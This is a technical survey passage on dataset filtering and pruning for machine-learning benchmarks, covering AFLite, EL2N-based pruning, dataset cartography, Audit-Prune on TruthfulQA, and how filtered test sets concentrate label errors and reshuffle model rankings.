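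But pretraining isn't enough when very little data remains. RoBERTa failed to learn from the filtered WinoGrande questions, a set about one-twentieth the size of the filtered SNLI set.

### When to drop the easy examples and when the hard ones

Sorscher and colleagues worked out how the best choice depends on the amount of data, using a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. A fixed linear rule, the "teacher", labels random points according to which side of a boundary they fall on. A second linear classifier, the "student", has to recover the rule from the labelled points. To decide which points to keep, one first trains a rough version of the student, the probe, for a short time and calculates a margin for each point:

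$$m^{\mu} = \mathbf{J}_{\text{probe}} \cdot (y^{\mu}\mathbf{x}^{\mu})$$

Here **x** is the point, *y* is its label (+1 or −1), and **J** contains the probe's weights. A point with a large margin is easy because it lies far from the probe's boundary on the correct side, while a point near the boundary has a small margin and is hard. A new student is trained on only the fraction *f* of points that are kept.

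The result depends on the number of data points per weight that the student has to learn. When there are many, keeping the hardest points gives a lower error than keeping the same number at random. When there are few, keeping the hardest is worse than random, and keeping the easiest works better. This is like drawing the border between two countries from a list of towns. Two towns that face each other across the border show one place it passes through but not which way it runs, while towns deep inside each country show roughly where each country lies. Once the rough outline is clear, only towns near the border add information.

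Sorscher and colleagues checked this prediction with a ResNet, a standard image network, on subsets of CIFAR-10. They ranked the photos by EL2N score, the average size of the error several networks make on an example early in training. The best strategy switched from keeping easy examples to keeping hard ones as the starting dataset grew, as the theory implies.

The theory also implies that deletion can help only up to a point when the ranking is imperfect. If the probe's weights point in exactly the same direction as the teacher's, one can delete a growing share of the data as the dataset grows and keep improving on random selection. If they are off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. AFLite's linear classifiers are imperfect probes too, since they measure how predictable an example is, which is only loosely related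 to how much a model would learn from it. Nobody knows the angle for real datasets, but the results on ImageNet were modest. With the best of the ten rankings that Sorscher and colleagues compared, one could delete about 20% of the images without a loss in performance, whereas AFLite had deleted 60%.

### Random deletion wins at the extreme

Later work has confirmed that keeping only hard examples fails when little data is left. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank examples by a score are generally unsuited to keeping 30% of the data or less. Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, measured how sharply accuracy falls as less data is kept. The table gives a ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images, which is 73.1% when it is trained on all the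 data.

| Share of ImageNet deleted | Random deletion | Hardest kept (EL2N) | Cho and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72.2 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| 50% | 70.3 | 67.2 | 72.3 |
| 70% | 66.7 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| 90% | 52.3 | 12.9 | 60.0 |

Cho and colleagues' method scores each image by how difficult it is and how much the model's prediction for it fluctuates early in training. It then draws images at random, with better odds for high scores, and shifts the odds towards easy images as more of the dataset is deleted. The shift matters more than the score. On CIFAR-10 with 90% deleted, keeping the hardest images by EL2N gave 38.7% accuracy, and random deletion gave 83.7%. Combining EL2N with Cho and colleagues' way of drawing images, which keeps a mixture of easy and hard ones, gave 87.0%.

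Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested two scores for choosing which training examples to delete, EL2N and a count of how often a network forgets an example it had learned. They deleted examples from CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and an artificial dataset until almost none were left. With moderate deletion, the scores beat random deletion by about two points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the other datasets. Near the end, random deletion was consistently better. Deleting the hardest examples first also did better than the intended order, which deletes the easiest first, but not as well as random deletion.

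Their explanation is that a group of examples can be redundant even though the model needs some of them. Suppose a dataset has a hundred nearly identical photos of a cat on a sofa. Each is easy and gets a low score, so a ranking made once at the start puts all hundred among the first to be deleted. Randomly deleting 90% of the dataset would leave about ten. AFLite is, in principle, less prone to this problem because it recalculates its scores after every round. As copies are deleted, the remaining ones become harder to predict and may survive. The WinoGrande result suggests that this protection can fail when AFLite cuts a dataset down to a few thousand examples.

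Wrong labels make the examples ranked hardest even worse to train on. When Freese and Theunissen gave 30% of the training examples a random wrong label, both scores ranked the mislabelled examples among the most valuable, and accuracy collapsed as the clean ones were removed first. Removing examples in the reverse order prevented this, and accuracy rose at first.

All these pruning results come from in-distribution test sets, so they can't show whether deleting easy examples weakens a model's reliance on cues.

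### Hard examples in data with known cues

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) used four image datasets in which a known cue correlates with the label. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most landbirds appear in front of land and most waterbirds in front of water. In cMNIST, a set of digits, the cue matches the label in 99.5% of the training images. The paper measures worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst. A model that judges birds by their background scores low on this measure because it does badly on landbirds over water, even if its average accuracy is high.

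| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Hardest 10% (EL2N) | Fazla and Hashemi's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| cMNIST | 56.6 | 1.8 | 52.7 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 35.2 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 28.5 | 84.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data worked better than training on a random tenth on two datasets and much worse on the other two. It beat training on the full data only on Waterbirds, where average accuracy over all test images fell from 98.0% to 89.5%. Fazla and Hashemi explain that a single difficulty score doesn't distinguish photos whose background suggests the wrong label from photos whose bird is hard to recognise. The first kind teaches a model not to rely on the background, while the second may teach it very little. AFLite's predictability score is also a single number, so it can't separate the two either.

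Their own method trains two models. The first gives extra weight to the examples it already finds easy, which makes it rely on the cue even more. The second learns what the first one misses. To select a tenth of the data, the method starts with the examples on which the first model does badly, then uses the second model's scores to fill any remaining places. On all four datasets, training on this tenth gave better worst-group accuracy than training on all the data. The method assumes that the network learns the cue faster than the real task, which may not be true of subtle cues.

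### Filtering tweets for toxic-language detection

In the cases so far, the labels were mostly right and the cues came from how people had collected the data. In toxic language detection, the people who labelled the data may themselves have relied on the cues. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 86,000 English tweets, 32,000 of them labelled "toxic". In this dataset, swear words and features of African American English both correlate with the toxic label, even though people often swear among friends. A classifier that learns these correlations flags harmless tweets, and flags those by Black authors more often.

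Zhou and colleagues compared AFLite with *dataset cartography*, a method from 2020 that sorts examples by how a model learns them. After each of the *E* passes through the training data, one records the probability *p* that the model gives to the correct label of example *i*. The average is the model's confidence, and the standard deviation is its variability:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i)-\mu_i\big)^2}$$

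The following invented examples show the three kinds of example that the method distinguishes.

| Probability of the correct label after passes 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | easy |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | hard |

AFLite measures whether classifiers can predict examples they haven't trained on, while cartography tracks a model's predictions on its own training examples. Cartography separates ambiguous examples from consistently hard ones, which are often mislabeled. On several language-understanding tasks, training on only ambiguous or hard examples gave good out-of-distribution results, while training on only easy ones gave poor results.

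For each method, Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the tweets, with the original proportion of toxic ones, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on them three times. The first column of figures below is the correlation in the training data between a tweet being labelled toxic and its containing a swear word that doesn't refer to any social group. The next two give the share of non-toxic tweets that the model wrongly flags, first among tweets with such words, then among tweets in African American English. The last is the difference between the percentages of African American and white authors' tweets that it flags, on a separate set where the authors had stated their race.

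| Training data | Correlation with swear words | Wrongly flagged, swear words (%) | Wrongly flagged, African American English (%) | Gap between authors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.67 | 64.7 | 16.8 | 5.4 |
| Random third | 0.67 | 67.2 | 16.7 | 5.0 |
| AFLite third | 0.60 | 68.0 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.58 | 64.4 | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Hard third | 0.58 | 62.0 | 13.7 | 5.3 |
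| Easy third | 0.77 | 60.3 | 19.5 | 7.8 |

AFLite weakened the link between swear words and the toxic label in the data, but the model trained on the result flagged harmless tweets with swear words as often as before. The model trained on the hard third from cartography did somewhat better on both kinds of harmless tweet and had an overall accuracy of 94.5%, against 94.2% for the full data, but the gap between authors was almost unchanged. The easy third had the strongest link between swear words and toxicity, yet the model trained on it flagged slightly fewer harmless tweets with swear words. Weakening a cue in the training data therefore does not guarantee that the model relies on it less.

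Filtering also worked less well than a method aimed at the cue when the cue was known in advance. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on swear words alone and combined it with the main model during training, so that the main model would rely less on them. This reduced the share of tweets with swear words that were wrongly flagged to 43.7%, although overall accuracy fell to 89.7%.

Filtering cannot correct a wrong label. To test how much the labels mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier classified the rewritten tweet as harmless, they changed the original's label to "non-toxic". This altered 954 of 8,260 labels, and when three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed on average with 84%. A model trained on the corrected data wrongly flagged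 12.7% of the harmless tweets in African American English, and the gap between authors shrank to 3.7 points, both lower than with any filtered set. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English and the model can itself produce toxic text. They recommend having speakers of the dialect label the tweets.

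## Which kinds of examples filtering discards

If one part of a task is much easier for the adversary than the rest, a filter that deletes examples removes most of that part, whether the adversary solves it through a spurious cue or has learned the skill.

### Skills the adversary has already learned

Bowman and Dahl start from validity, the requirement that a clearly higher score on a benchmark should be strong evidence of greater ability at the task. A valid test must reflect the full range of language in its domain and have some plausible way of testing every behaviour the task calls for. It must also have too few cues for any system to come near human scores without those behaviours. Filtering helps remove the cues, but it can reduce coverage by deleting examples that test skills the task needs and the adversary already has.

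They call this behaviour "mode-seeking" as opposed to "mass covering". When one distribution approximates another, a mass-covering approximation gives some weight to everything in the original. A mode-seeking one concentrates on a few of its peaks, as a filtered test concentrates on the examples the adversary gets wrong.

Suppose a reading test has 1,000 yes/no questions, 250 for each of four skills, and someone deletes every question that the adversary answers correctly.

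| Skill | Questions before | Adversary answers correctly | Questions left | Share of the filtered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 250 | 245 | 5 | 2% |
| Pronouns | 250 | 180 | 70 | 23% |
| Arithmetic | 250 | 150 | 100 | 33% |
| Order of events | 250 | 125 | 125 | 42% |

Suppose two new models differ only on negation. One gets 245 of the original negation questions right, and the other guesses and gets 125. They are 12 points apart on the full test, but the filtered test keeps only five negation questions, so they can differ there by at most 1.7 points. Some of those five questions probably survived only because their labels are wrong.

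AFLite is less drastic than this, since it deletes an example only if most of its linear classifiers predict the label correctly. But if the adversary's features encode the answers to the negation questions, AFLite will delete most of those questions too. AFLite recalculates scores after each round, but this may not help much, since later rounds removed comparatively few examples when Phang and colleagues filtered validation sets.

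How much the loss matters depends on whether later models share the adversary's strengths. If they all handle negation, the 250 negation questions add the same points to every score and make small improvements harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl themselves want benchmarks that can detect such improvements. A few thousand questions are enough to detect a rise from 80% to 81%, but detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many. A test with harder questions can therefore be smaller.

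A later model with a different design or training data may lack a skill that the adversary had, and a filtered test would not reveal the gap. Bowman and Dahl suggest evaluating models frequently on an ordinary benchmark and occasionally holding competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions each system gets wrong.

### Words that occur with only one label

Filtering can also remove vocabulary. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. They argue that language understanding is such a task. The word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

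Datasets depart from this ideal because people write them. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as a form of rejection. A person thinks of an unbiased example with one of two labels. If it combines word *i* with label 0, the person discards it with probability *rᵢ* and thinks of another. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with label 1 is then

$$p_b(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \frac{1}{2 - r_i}$$

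The share is one half if the person rejects none of these combinations, two thirds if they reject half, and 1 if they reject all of them. Collecting more data from the same people doesn't change the expected share.

To find such words in a real dataset, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share *p̂* of a word's *n* occurrences under a label with the share *p₀* expected without bias:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

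SNLI has three labels, so *p₀* is one third. Poliak and colleagues counted the word "nobody" 52 times in the hypotheses, always with contradictions, which gives it a *z* of about 10. A hypothetical word with 10,000 occurrences, 36% of them under one label, has a *z* of 5.7. Both exceed the significance threshold of about 5 set by a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. The test therefore also picks out common words that are only slightly skewed toward one label. The two strongest signs of a neutral pair in SNLI are "for" and "to".

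Gardner and colleagues find it "somewhat unsatisfying to remove entire instances because of bias in a single feature". They add that when *rᵢ* is close to 1, filtering could effectively remove the word from the data. Their example is "nobody", which hardly ever occurs with a label other than contradiction, so deleting the contradictions that contain it leaves almost no sentences with the word. A model trained on the remaining data gets almost no practice with "nobody", and a test made from that data hardly covers it. Gardner and colleagues present this as an intuition, without a rigorous analysis. AFLite scores whole examples, so an unusual sentence with "nobody" might survive.

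They also found evidence in favour of filtering. They repeated their test on the part of SNLI that dataset cartography classes as ambiguous, after balancing its labels, and compared the result with that from a random sample of the same size, since a smaller dataset produces fewer significant results anyway. Far fewer words correlated with a label in the ambiguous part, and the reduction included both weak and extreme correlations. But the test covers only words that occur in the data, so removing a biased word altogether would also count as an improvement.

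Schwartz and Stanovsky object that removing correlations can go too far. As adversaries get stronger, they detect subtler correlations, so repeated filtering moves a dataset towards having none, at which point models can learn nothing from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky's example is the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the result by itself, but the two together determine it. Adding each pair again with the opposite result balances the pairs as well, and then no model can learn the function.

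In language, the lost correlations would include common sense, such as the knowledge that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Readers need such defaults because most texts leave out much of the context. By Gardner and colleagues' definition, a test of understanding should control for the link between gifts and happiness too, although they grant that a system built only to sort film reviews benefits from knowing that "amazing" usually signals a positive one. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that removing some correlations can improve generalisation, but they leave open whether any amount of filtering can remove all the misleading ones and still leave something to learn.

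### How the retained examples differ

Le Bras and colleagues print six SNLI pairs that AFLite removed and six that it kept. One removed hypothesis contains the familiar sleeping cue, with a woman "preparing to sleep on a treadmill" where the premise has her preparing to run. Another removed pair has the hypothesis "A man smiles" and a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand. One of the kept pairs requires recognising that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight. Le Bras and colleagues comment that the removed pairs share more words between premise and hypothesis and that the kept ones require subtler understanding.

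The pair about the smiling man is easy, but it tests a real skill, recognizing that a statement stays true when someone leaves out details. Removing it is a small example of the loss that Bowman and Dahl describe. Twelve selected pairs can't show how often this happens.

Filtering also shifted the labels towards neutral, although Le Bras and colleagues give no figures. The original SNLI has about as many neutral pairs as contradictions, so contradictions must have been easier for the filter's classifiers to predict.

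Filtering can also make an uneven label distribution more even. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering*, adapted AFLite to MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking hotels, restaurants and trains. The system has to name the right entity, such as a restaurant or a town, and ten entities account for about 64% of all occurrences. The frequent entities were easiest for the classifiers to predict, so the filter mainly deleted examples of those, which evened out the distribution.

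Filtering lowered the model's F1 score, which measures how accurately it names entities, from 36.7 to 31.4 on ordinary conversations. But when the researchers replaced some of the users' words with paraphrases, the model with filtering scored 27.2 and the one without it scored 11.3.

Label counts measure only how evenly a dataset covers its possible answers, not whether the remaining contradictions still include every type of contradiction. Label imbalance is easy to prevent by filtering each label separately, or by fixing the proportions as Zhou and colleagues did with toxic tweets.

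For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues measured variety by the cosine similarity of the photos' EfficientNet-B7 features, which is 1 when two photos' features point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. In the two classes they show, monarch butterflies and chickadees, the photos that AFLite kept were less similar to one another than those it removed. The kept photos included a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. They conclude that the filtered set is a more accurate benchmark for image classification.

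The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. AFLite had selected the photos using features from the same network, and photos close together in those features are the ones a linear classifier predicts most easily, so some of the extra variety follows from the selection. Average similarity also measures how spread out the photos are, not how many kinds remain. Suppose a class has three nearly identical photos of adult butterflies, one of a cocoon and one of a caterpillar. If the adult photos have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and every other pair has a similarity of 0.30, the average over all ten pairs is about 0.50. If a filter deletes all three adults, the average falls to 0.30, so the class looks more varied although it no longer contains an adult butterfly.

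Vocabulary measures can be misread in a similar way. *DQI* (2020), a guide to an index of data quality, gives a vocabulary score of 7.66 to the part of SNLI that AFLite kept and 6.16 to the part it removed. But the kept part is smaller, and a smaller set of sentences usually has more distinct words per sentence because words have had less chance to repeat. On the index's three other components, the kept part scored higher on one and lower on two.

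*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of how well explanations help to predict a language model's behaviour, filtered its question templates by the model's answers. It sampled 32 questions from each template, dropped templates on which the answers hardly differed, and then kept the 15 on which a simple logistic regression was worst at predicting the model. The model's probabilities of answering "Yes" varied more after filtering. This is close to what the filter selected for, since answers that never change are easy to predict, and it doesn't show whether the questions cover more situations.

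Zellers and colleagues ranked SWAG's verbs by frequency and added up how much of the text the most common ones account for. SWAG depends less on its most common verbs than SNLI does. Its verbs are also more evenly distributed than MultiNLI's for roughly the first 120, after which MultiNLI's are slightly more even. Using a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, they found topics such as ball games, cooking and dancing, and each of the eleven they list makes up between 4% and 6.1% of the dataset. SWAG also has a vocabulary of about 21,000 words and 452,683 different endings.

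The verb and topic measures capture the range of everyday activity in SWAG, and the count of endings shows that few of them repeat word for word. All of these measures describe the finished dataset. Zellers and colleagues did not use them to compare the data before and after filtering, so their claim that adversarial filtering increased the "diversity of situations" remains untested. Much of the variety surely comes from the video captions. SWAG's filtering loop can't delete a topic as AFLite might, although the later human check did drop some questions.

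### Varying or adding examples

A procedure that keeps the questions can still produce distractors that are too alike. Bhargava and Ng tried to avoid this in DiscoSense with a variant they call conditional adversarial filtering, because the generator, CTRL, generates text for a given connective. They trained 20 copies of CTRL on the same text in different random orders and placed them in a queue.

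The first three copies of the generator write the three initial distractors for each question. In each round, the adversary trains from scratch and answers the questions. Where it answers correctly, the procedure removes the distractor it found easiest to reject, and the next copy in the queue writes a new one. Each copy gets seven or eight turns over about 150 rounds. SWAG's loop, by contrast, could choose only from endings written before it started.

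Bhargava and Ng did not measure whether the 20 copies produced more varied distractors than one would have. They found that CTRL had slightly lower perplexity than GPT-2 XL, a model of similar size that had not learned to treat connectives as instructions (2.39 against 2.53). This suggests that CTRL's endings were more fluent, but not that they were more varied. Copies with the same design and training text may well share the same tendencies, which would fit with ELECTRA's success on the finished dataset.

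DiscoSense lost some coverage before the filtering began. Bhargava and Ng kept 37 of the 174 connectives in its source data. They dropped words such as "and", "before" and "after" because too many different endings would make sense after them. As a result, the dataset does not test some of the most common connections between events.

Editing examples can also weaken a cue without discarding any. Someone changes a few words of an existing example, relabels the result and adds it to the data. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edits remove single-word correlations if the label changes about half the time for each word. In edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all words were within the range expected by chance.

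When editors rewrote a set of IMDb film reviews so that every label changed, the correlations between words and labels were as widespread as before. If every favourable review that contains "amazing" becomes unfavourable but keeps the word, "amazing" now predicts the opposite label. Editing also takes much more human work than filtering, and Gardner and colleagues doubt that people's edits can fully satisfy the assumptions of their analysis.

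### Removing only named cues

If deletion is necessary, a filter can lose less by using features that have little to do with the skill being tested. Audit-Prune, the targeted filter that Namjoo and colleagues used on TruthfulQA, uses six features of each answer: the number of negations, whether it begins with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length, and the share of distinct words. The user sets a target AUC in advance, and the procedure tries to meet it while keeping as many question pairs as possible.

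1. Train a logistic regression to separate true from false answers using the six features, and measure its AUC by cross-validation, with both answers to a question always in the same part of the data.
2. If the AUC is above the target, give each pair a score for how strongly it supports the cues the classifier uses.
3. Remove the highest-scoring pair, then return to step 1 with the remaining pairs.
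4. Once the AUC reaches the target, go through the removed pairs and put back each one that does not raise it above the target again. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.

The score of pair *i* is

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here Δ*z* with subscripts *i* and *f* is the difference between the true and false answers of pair *i* on feature *f*, in standard deviations. The bar marks the average over the dataset, and β is the weight the classifier gives the feature. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise.

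Suppose there are only two features, negations with a weight of 0.8 and length with a weight of 0.2, and true answers tend to have more negations and more words. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations but is shorter scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A pair whose false answer has more negations, and whose true answer is one standard deviation longer, scores only 0.2. The procedure removes the first pair and keeps the second, which makes negations a weaker cue to the true answer.

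With a target AUC of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, or 60%. The target limits how many pairs it removes, and putting pairs back often recovered 50 or more. A version that ranked the pairs only once, at the start, could not bring the AUC below 0.583 however many it removed, while the full procedure, which recalculates the scores, reached 0.51 and still kept 401 pairs.

Audit-Prune outperforms AFLite and random deletion at three other sizes as well as at 476 pairs, again measured by the AUC of the six features on the remaining pairs.

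| Pairs kept | Random deletion | AFLite | Audit-Prune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.710 | 0.586 | 0.519 |
| 476 | 0.715 | 0.603 | 0.528 |
| 536 | 0.716 | 0.610 | 0.556 |
| 588 | 0.713 | 0.640 | 0.580 |

This comparison measures the same features that Audit-Prune filters on. Training classifiers on the cleaned pairs provides a more independent check. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, each using the frozen features of a different language model. They tested the classifiers on 131 new questions in which the false answers, rather than the true ones, had the negations, hedging and greater length. Training on the cleaned pairs instead of all 790 made five of the nine significantly more accurate on these questions. The accuracy of the classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still worse than guessing. On 131 questions with naturally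 written answers, none of the nine changed significantly, so the smaller training set did no clear harm there.

The pruning was spread across TruthfulQA's subjects. All 37 categories kept at least one pair, though this doesn't rule out heavy losses in some of them. The "adversarial" questions kept 56% of their pairs, and the other questions kept 65%.

Because the procedure targets only named cues, it may miss many others. Namjoo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a fine-tuned language model chose the right answer 83% of the time without the question, against 68.9% for their six features. Some of that difference must come from knowledge, since one can often judge whether a statement is true without the question, but some may come from cues that no one has listed. The features describe only the answers, so the procedure also misses cues in the relation between question and answer,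 like the word overlap that HANS exposed. Its lists of negations and hedges are in English and would need replacing for other languages.

Even a named cue can be legitimate evidence. The natural true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial, so these pairs score highest and Audit-Prune removes them first. Audit-Prune therefore also thins out one kind of example, but anyone can count how many denials remain, which is much harder to do for the examples AFLite's classifiers found easy.

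## How filtered test sets affect labels and model rankings

Adversarial filtering tends to keep mislabelled examples, because an adversary that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples, 20 of them mislabelled, and an adversary answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. Filtering deletes every example on which the adversary's answer matches the label, which removes 882 correctly labelled examples and leaves 98. If the adversary never matches a wrong label, all 20 mislabelled examples also remain. They now make up about 17% of the 118 remaining examples, up from 2% of the original test, so a model that answers every question correctly would score only about 83%.

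A better adversary makes this worse, because it removes more of the sound examples and none of the mislabelled ones. If a share *ε* of the original labels is wrong and the adversary is right on a share *a* of the sound examples, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

| Adversary's accuracy on sound examples | Sound examples left | Mislabelled examples left | Share mislabelled |
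|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

In practice an adversary will match some wrong labels, by luck or because it learned from the annotators who made the mistakes. If it matched five of the 20, 15 errors would remain among 113 examples, or 13%. AFLite also deletes fewer examples than this simple rule, and the additional correctly labeled examples it keeps lower the error rate.

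The remaining label errors distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models do equally well on the correctly labeled examples, but one reproduces ten of the 20 wrong labels and the other reproduces none. The first model is worse, yet it leads by one point on the original test and by 8.5 points on the filtered one.

### Annotators disagree about the examples that survive

Phang and colleagues measured something close to this in their experiments with 18 adversaries, using the five crowd workers' labels for each validation example in SNLI and MultiNLI. The table shows the average percentage of workers who agreed with the official label, for examples that AFLite removed in its first round and for those it kept to the end.

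| Adversary | MultiNLI, removed first | MultiNLI, kept | SNLI, removed first | SNLI, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole set) | | 88.5 | | 88.1 |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 90.4 | 87.2 | 89.8 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 91.0 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 90.8 | 75.4 | 89.7 | 75.0 |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 90.6 | 73.2 | 89.6 | 73.2 |

An official label needs at least three of the five votes, so average agreement with it cannot fall below 60%. With the strongest adversary, agreement fell more than half of the way to that minimum, from about 4.4 workers in five to 3.7. Agreement on the examples removed first hardly changed between adversaries, so the easy examples are also the ones people label consistently. On these two datasets, the stronger adversaries did not consistently keep fewer examples, so shrinking the set does not explain the decline.

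According to Phang and colleagues, low agreement among workers can mean that an example is difficult and careless workers made mistakes, that it is ambiguous, or that it is mislabelled. They could not tell these cases apart, and all three are problems for a test scored by accuracy. If workers split three to two on an example, a model that gives the minority's answer scores zero on it, the same as a model that gives an absurd answer. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

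### Rankings that change with the adversary

Phang and colleagues also tested all 18 models on every filtered version of each validation set, which gave them 18 rankings per dataset to compare with the ranking on the unfiltered set. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three AFLite runs.

On SNLI and MultiNLI, the models' ranking changed greatly from one adversary to another, and all of them scored between about 35% and 45% on the test sets filtered with the strongest adversaries. On the commonsense datasets Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order also depended on the adversary.

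Filtering hurt models most when they were built on the same pretrained network as the adversary. On a test set filtered with its own base network, a model usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. The weakest models did not fall because they were already at the bottom. The evaluated model and the adversary had been fine-tuned separately, the adversary on only a small part of the training data, so sharing the pretrained weights was enough to cause the drop.

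The weaker models, the MiniBERTas and BERT-Base, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Some examples may be easier for weak models than for strong ones. Or weak models may follow crude rules such as word overlap. A weak adversary would then keep the examples that break those rules, and weak models would score below chance on them, while a strong adversary would answer those examples correctly and so remove them.

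They offer two interpretations of the shuffled rankings. One is that adversarially filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models. The other is that a strong adversary leaves mostly examples on which every model is guessing, so their order is random. Hypothetically, if 1,000 examples remain and the models score around 40%, chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points. If 18 models are spread evenly over a ten-point band, they are only 0.6 points apart, so chance could easily reorder them.

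A larger filtered test would recover a stable order wherever the models still differ if noise is the problem, but it would only measure the distorted order more precisely if filtering works against particular models. Noise cannot explain the penalty for sharing the adversary's base, because random shuffling would have moved low-ranked models up about as often as it moved high-ranked ones down.

Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, for which people wrote examples to fool a model, show a similar pattern. RoBERTa-Large was the model to fool in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI. On those rounds, most models score at chance and the largest DeBERTa models score above it, but RoBERTa-Large scores markedly below it. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, since only two of their models had served as adversaries in these datasets. They advise testing with many different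 models and never using the adversary to judge how hard a dataset is. They add that combining several adversaries might spread the penalty across models, but it would take more compute and would not help with the low-agreement examples, which filtering selected disproportionately with every adversary.

### What a vote costs the model that casts it

Builders of newer tests often have several language models answer each candidate question, instead of using classifiers, and drop the questions that too many of the models get right. MMLU-Pro's builders removed questions that more than four of eight models had answered correctly. One criterion for including a task in BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, was that fewer than half of a panel of models had solved it.

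Justin Li proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a model can never gain from its own vote under such a rule. For example, MMLU-Pro's rule removes a question if at least five models in a panel of eight answer it correctly. One model's vote therefore matters only when exactly four of the other seven answer correctly. In that case, its vote removes the question if it answered correctly and keeps the question if it answered wrongly.

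To state the size of the effect, call the member *m*, and let *H* be the set of questions the panel keeps. Now give *m*'s seat to an outside model and call the new set *H′*. Suppose *p* questions leave the set, all of which *m* had failed, and *q* questions enter, all of which *m* had solved. Writing *A* for *m*'s accuracy,

$$A(H') - A(H) = \frac{p\,A(H') + q\,\big(1 - A(H')\big)}{|H|} \ge 0$$

Suppose *m* solves 30 of the 100 questions in *H*. If the outside model replaces *m* on the panel, five questions that *m* failed leave the set and three that it solved enter, so *m* now solves 33 of 98, or 33.7%. Voting therefore lowered its score by 3.7 points. The result holds for any panel, threshold and pool of questions, but only if the same answers are used for both the vote and the score.

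Li then used archived results and randomly drawn panels to measure how many points a member loses through its own vote. Li scored each member twice, once with an outside model in its place and once with the same outside model in another member's place. On BigCodeBench, the loss was 4.07 points with eight-model panels and 0.39 with 96-model panels. On MMLU, it was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Doubling the panel roughly halved the loss on BigCodeBench but reduced it less on MMLU.

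The penalty also applies to answers that weren't used in the vote. BigCodeBench has two versions of each task, one with a detailed specification and one with a shorter instruction in plain language. Li based the panels' votes on answers to the detailed version and scored the models on the shorter one. Panel members still lost 1.24 points, about a third of what they lost on the answers used in the vote.

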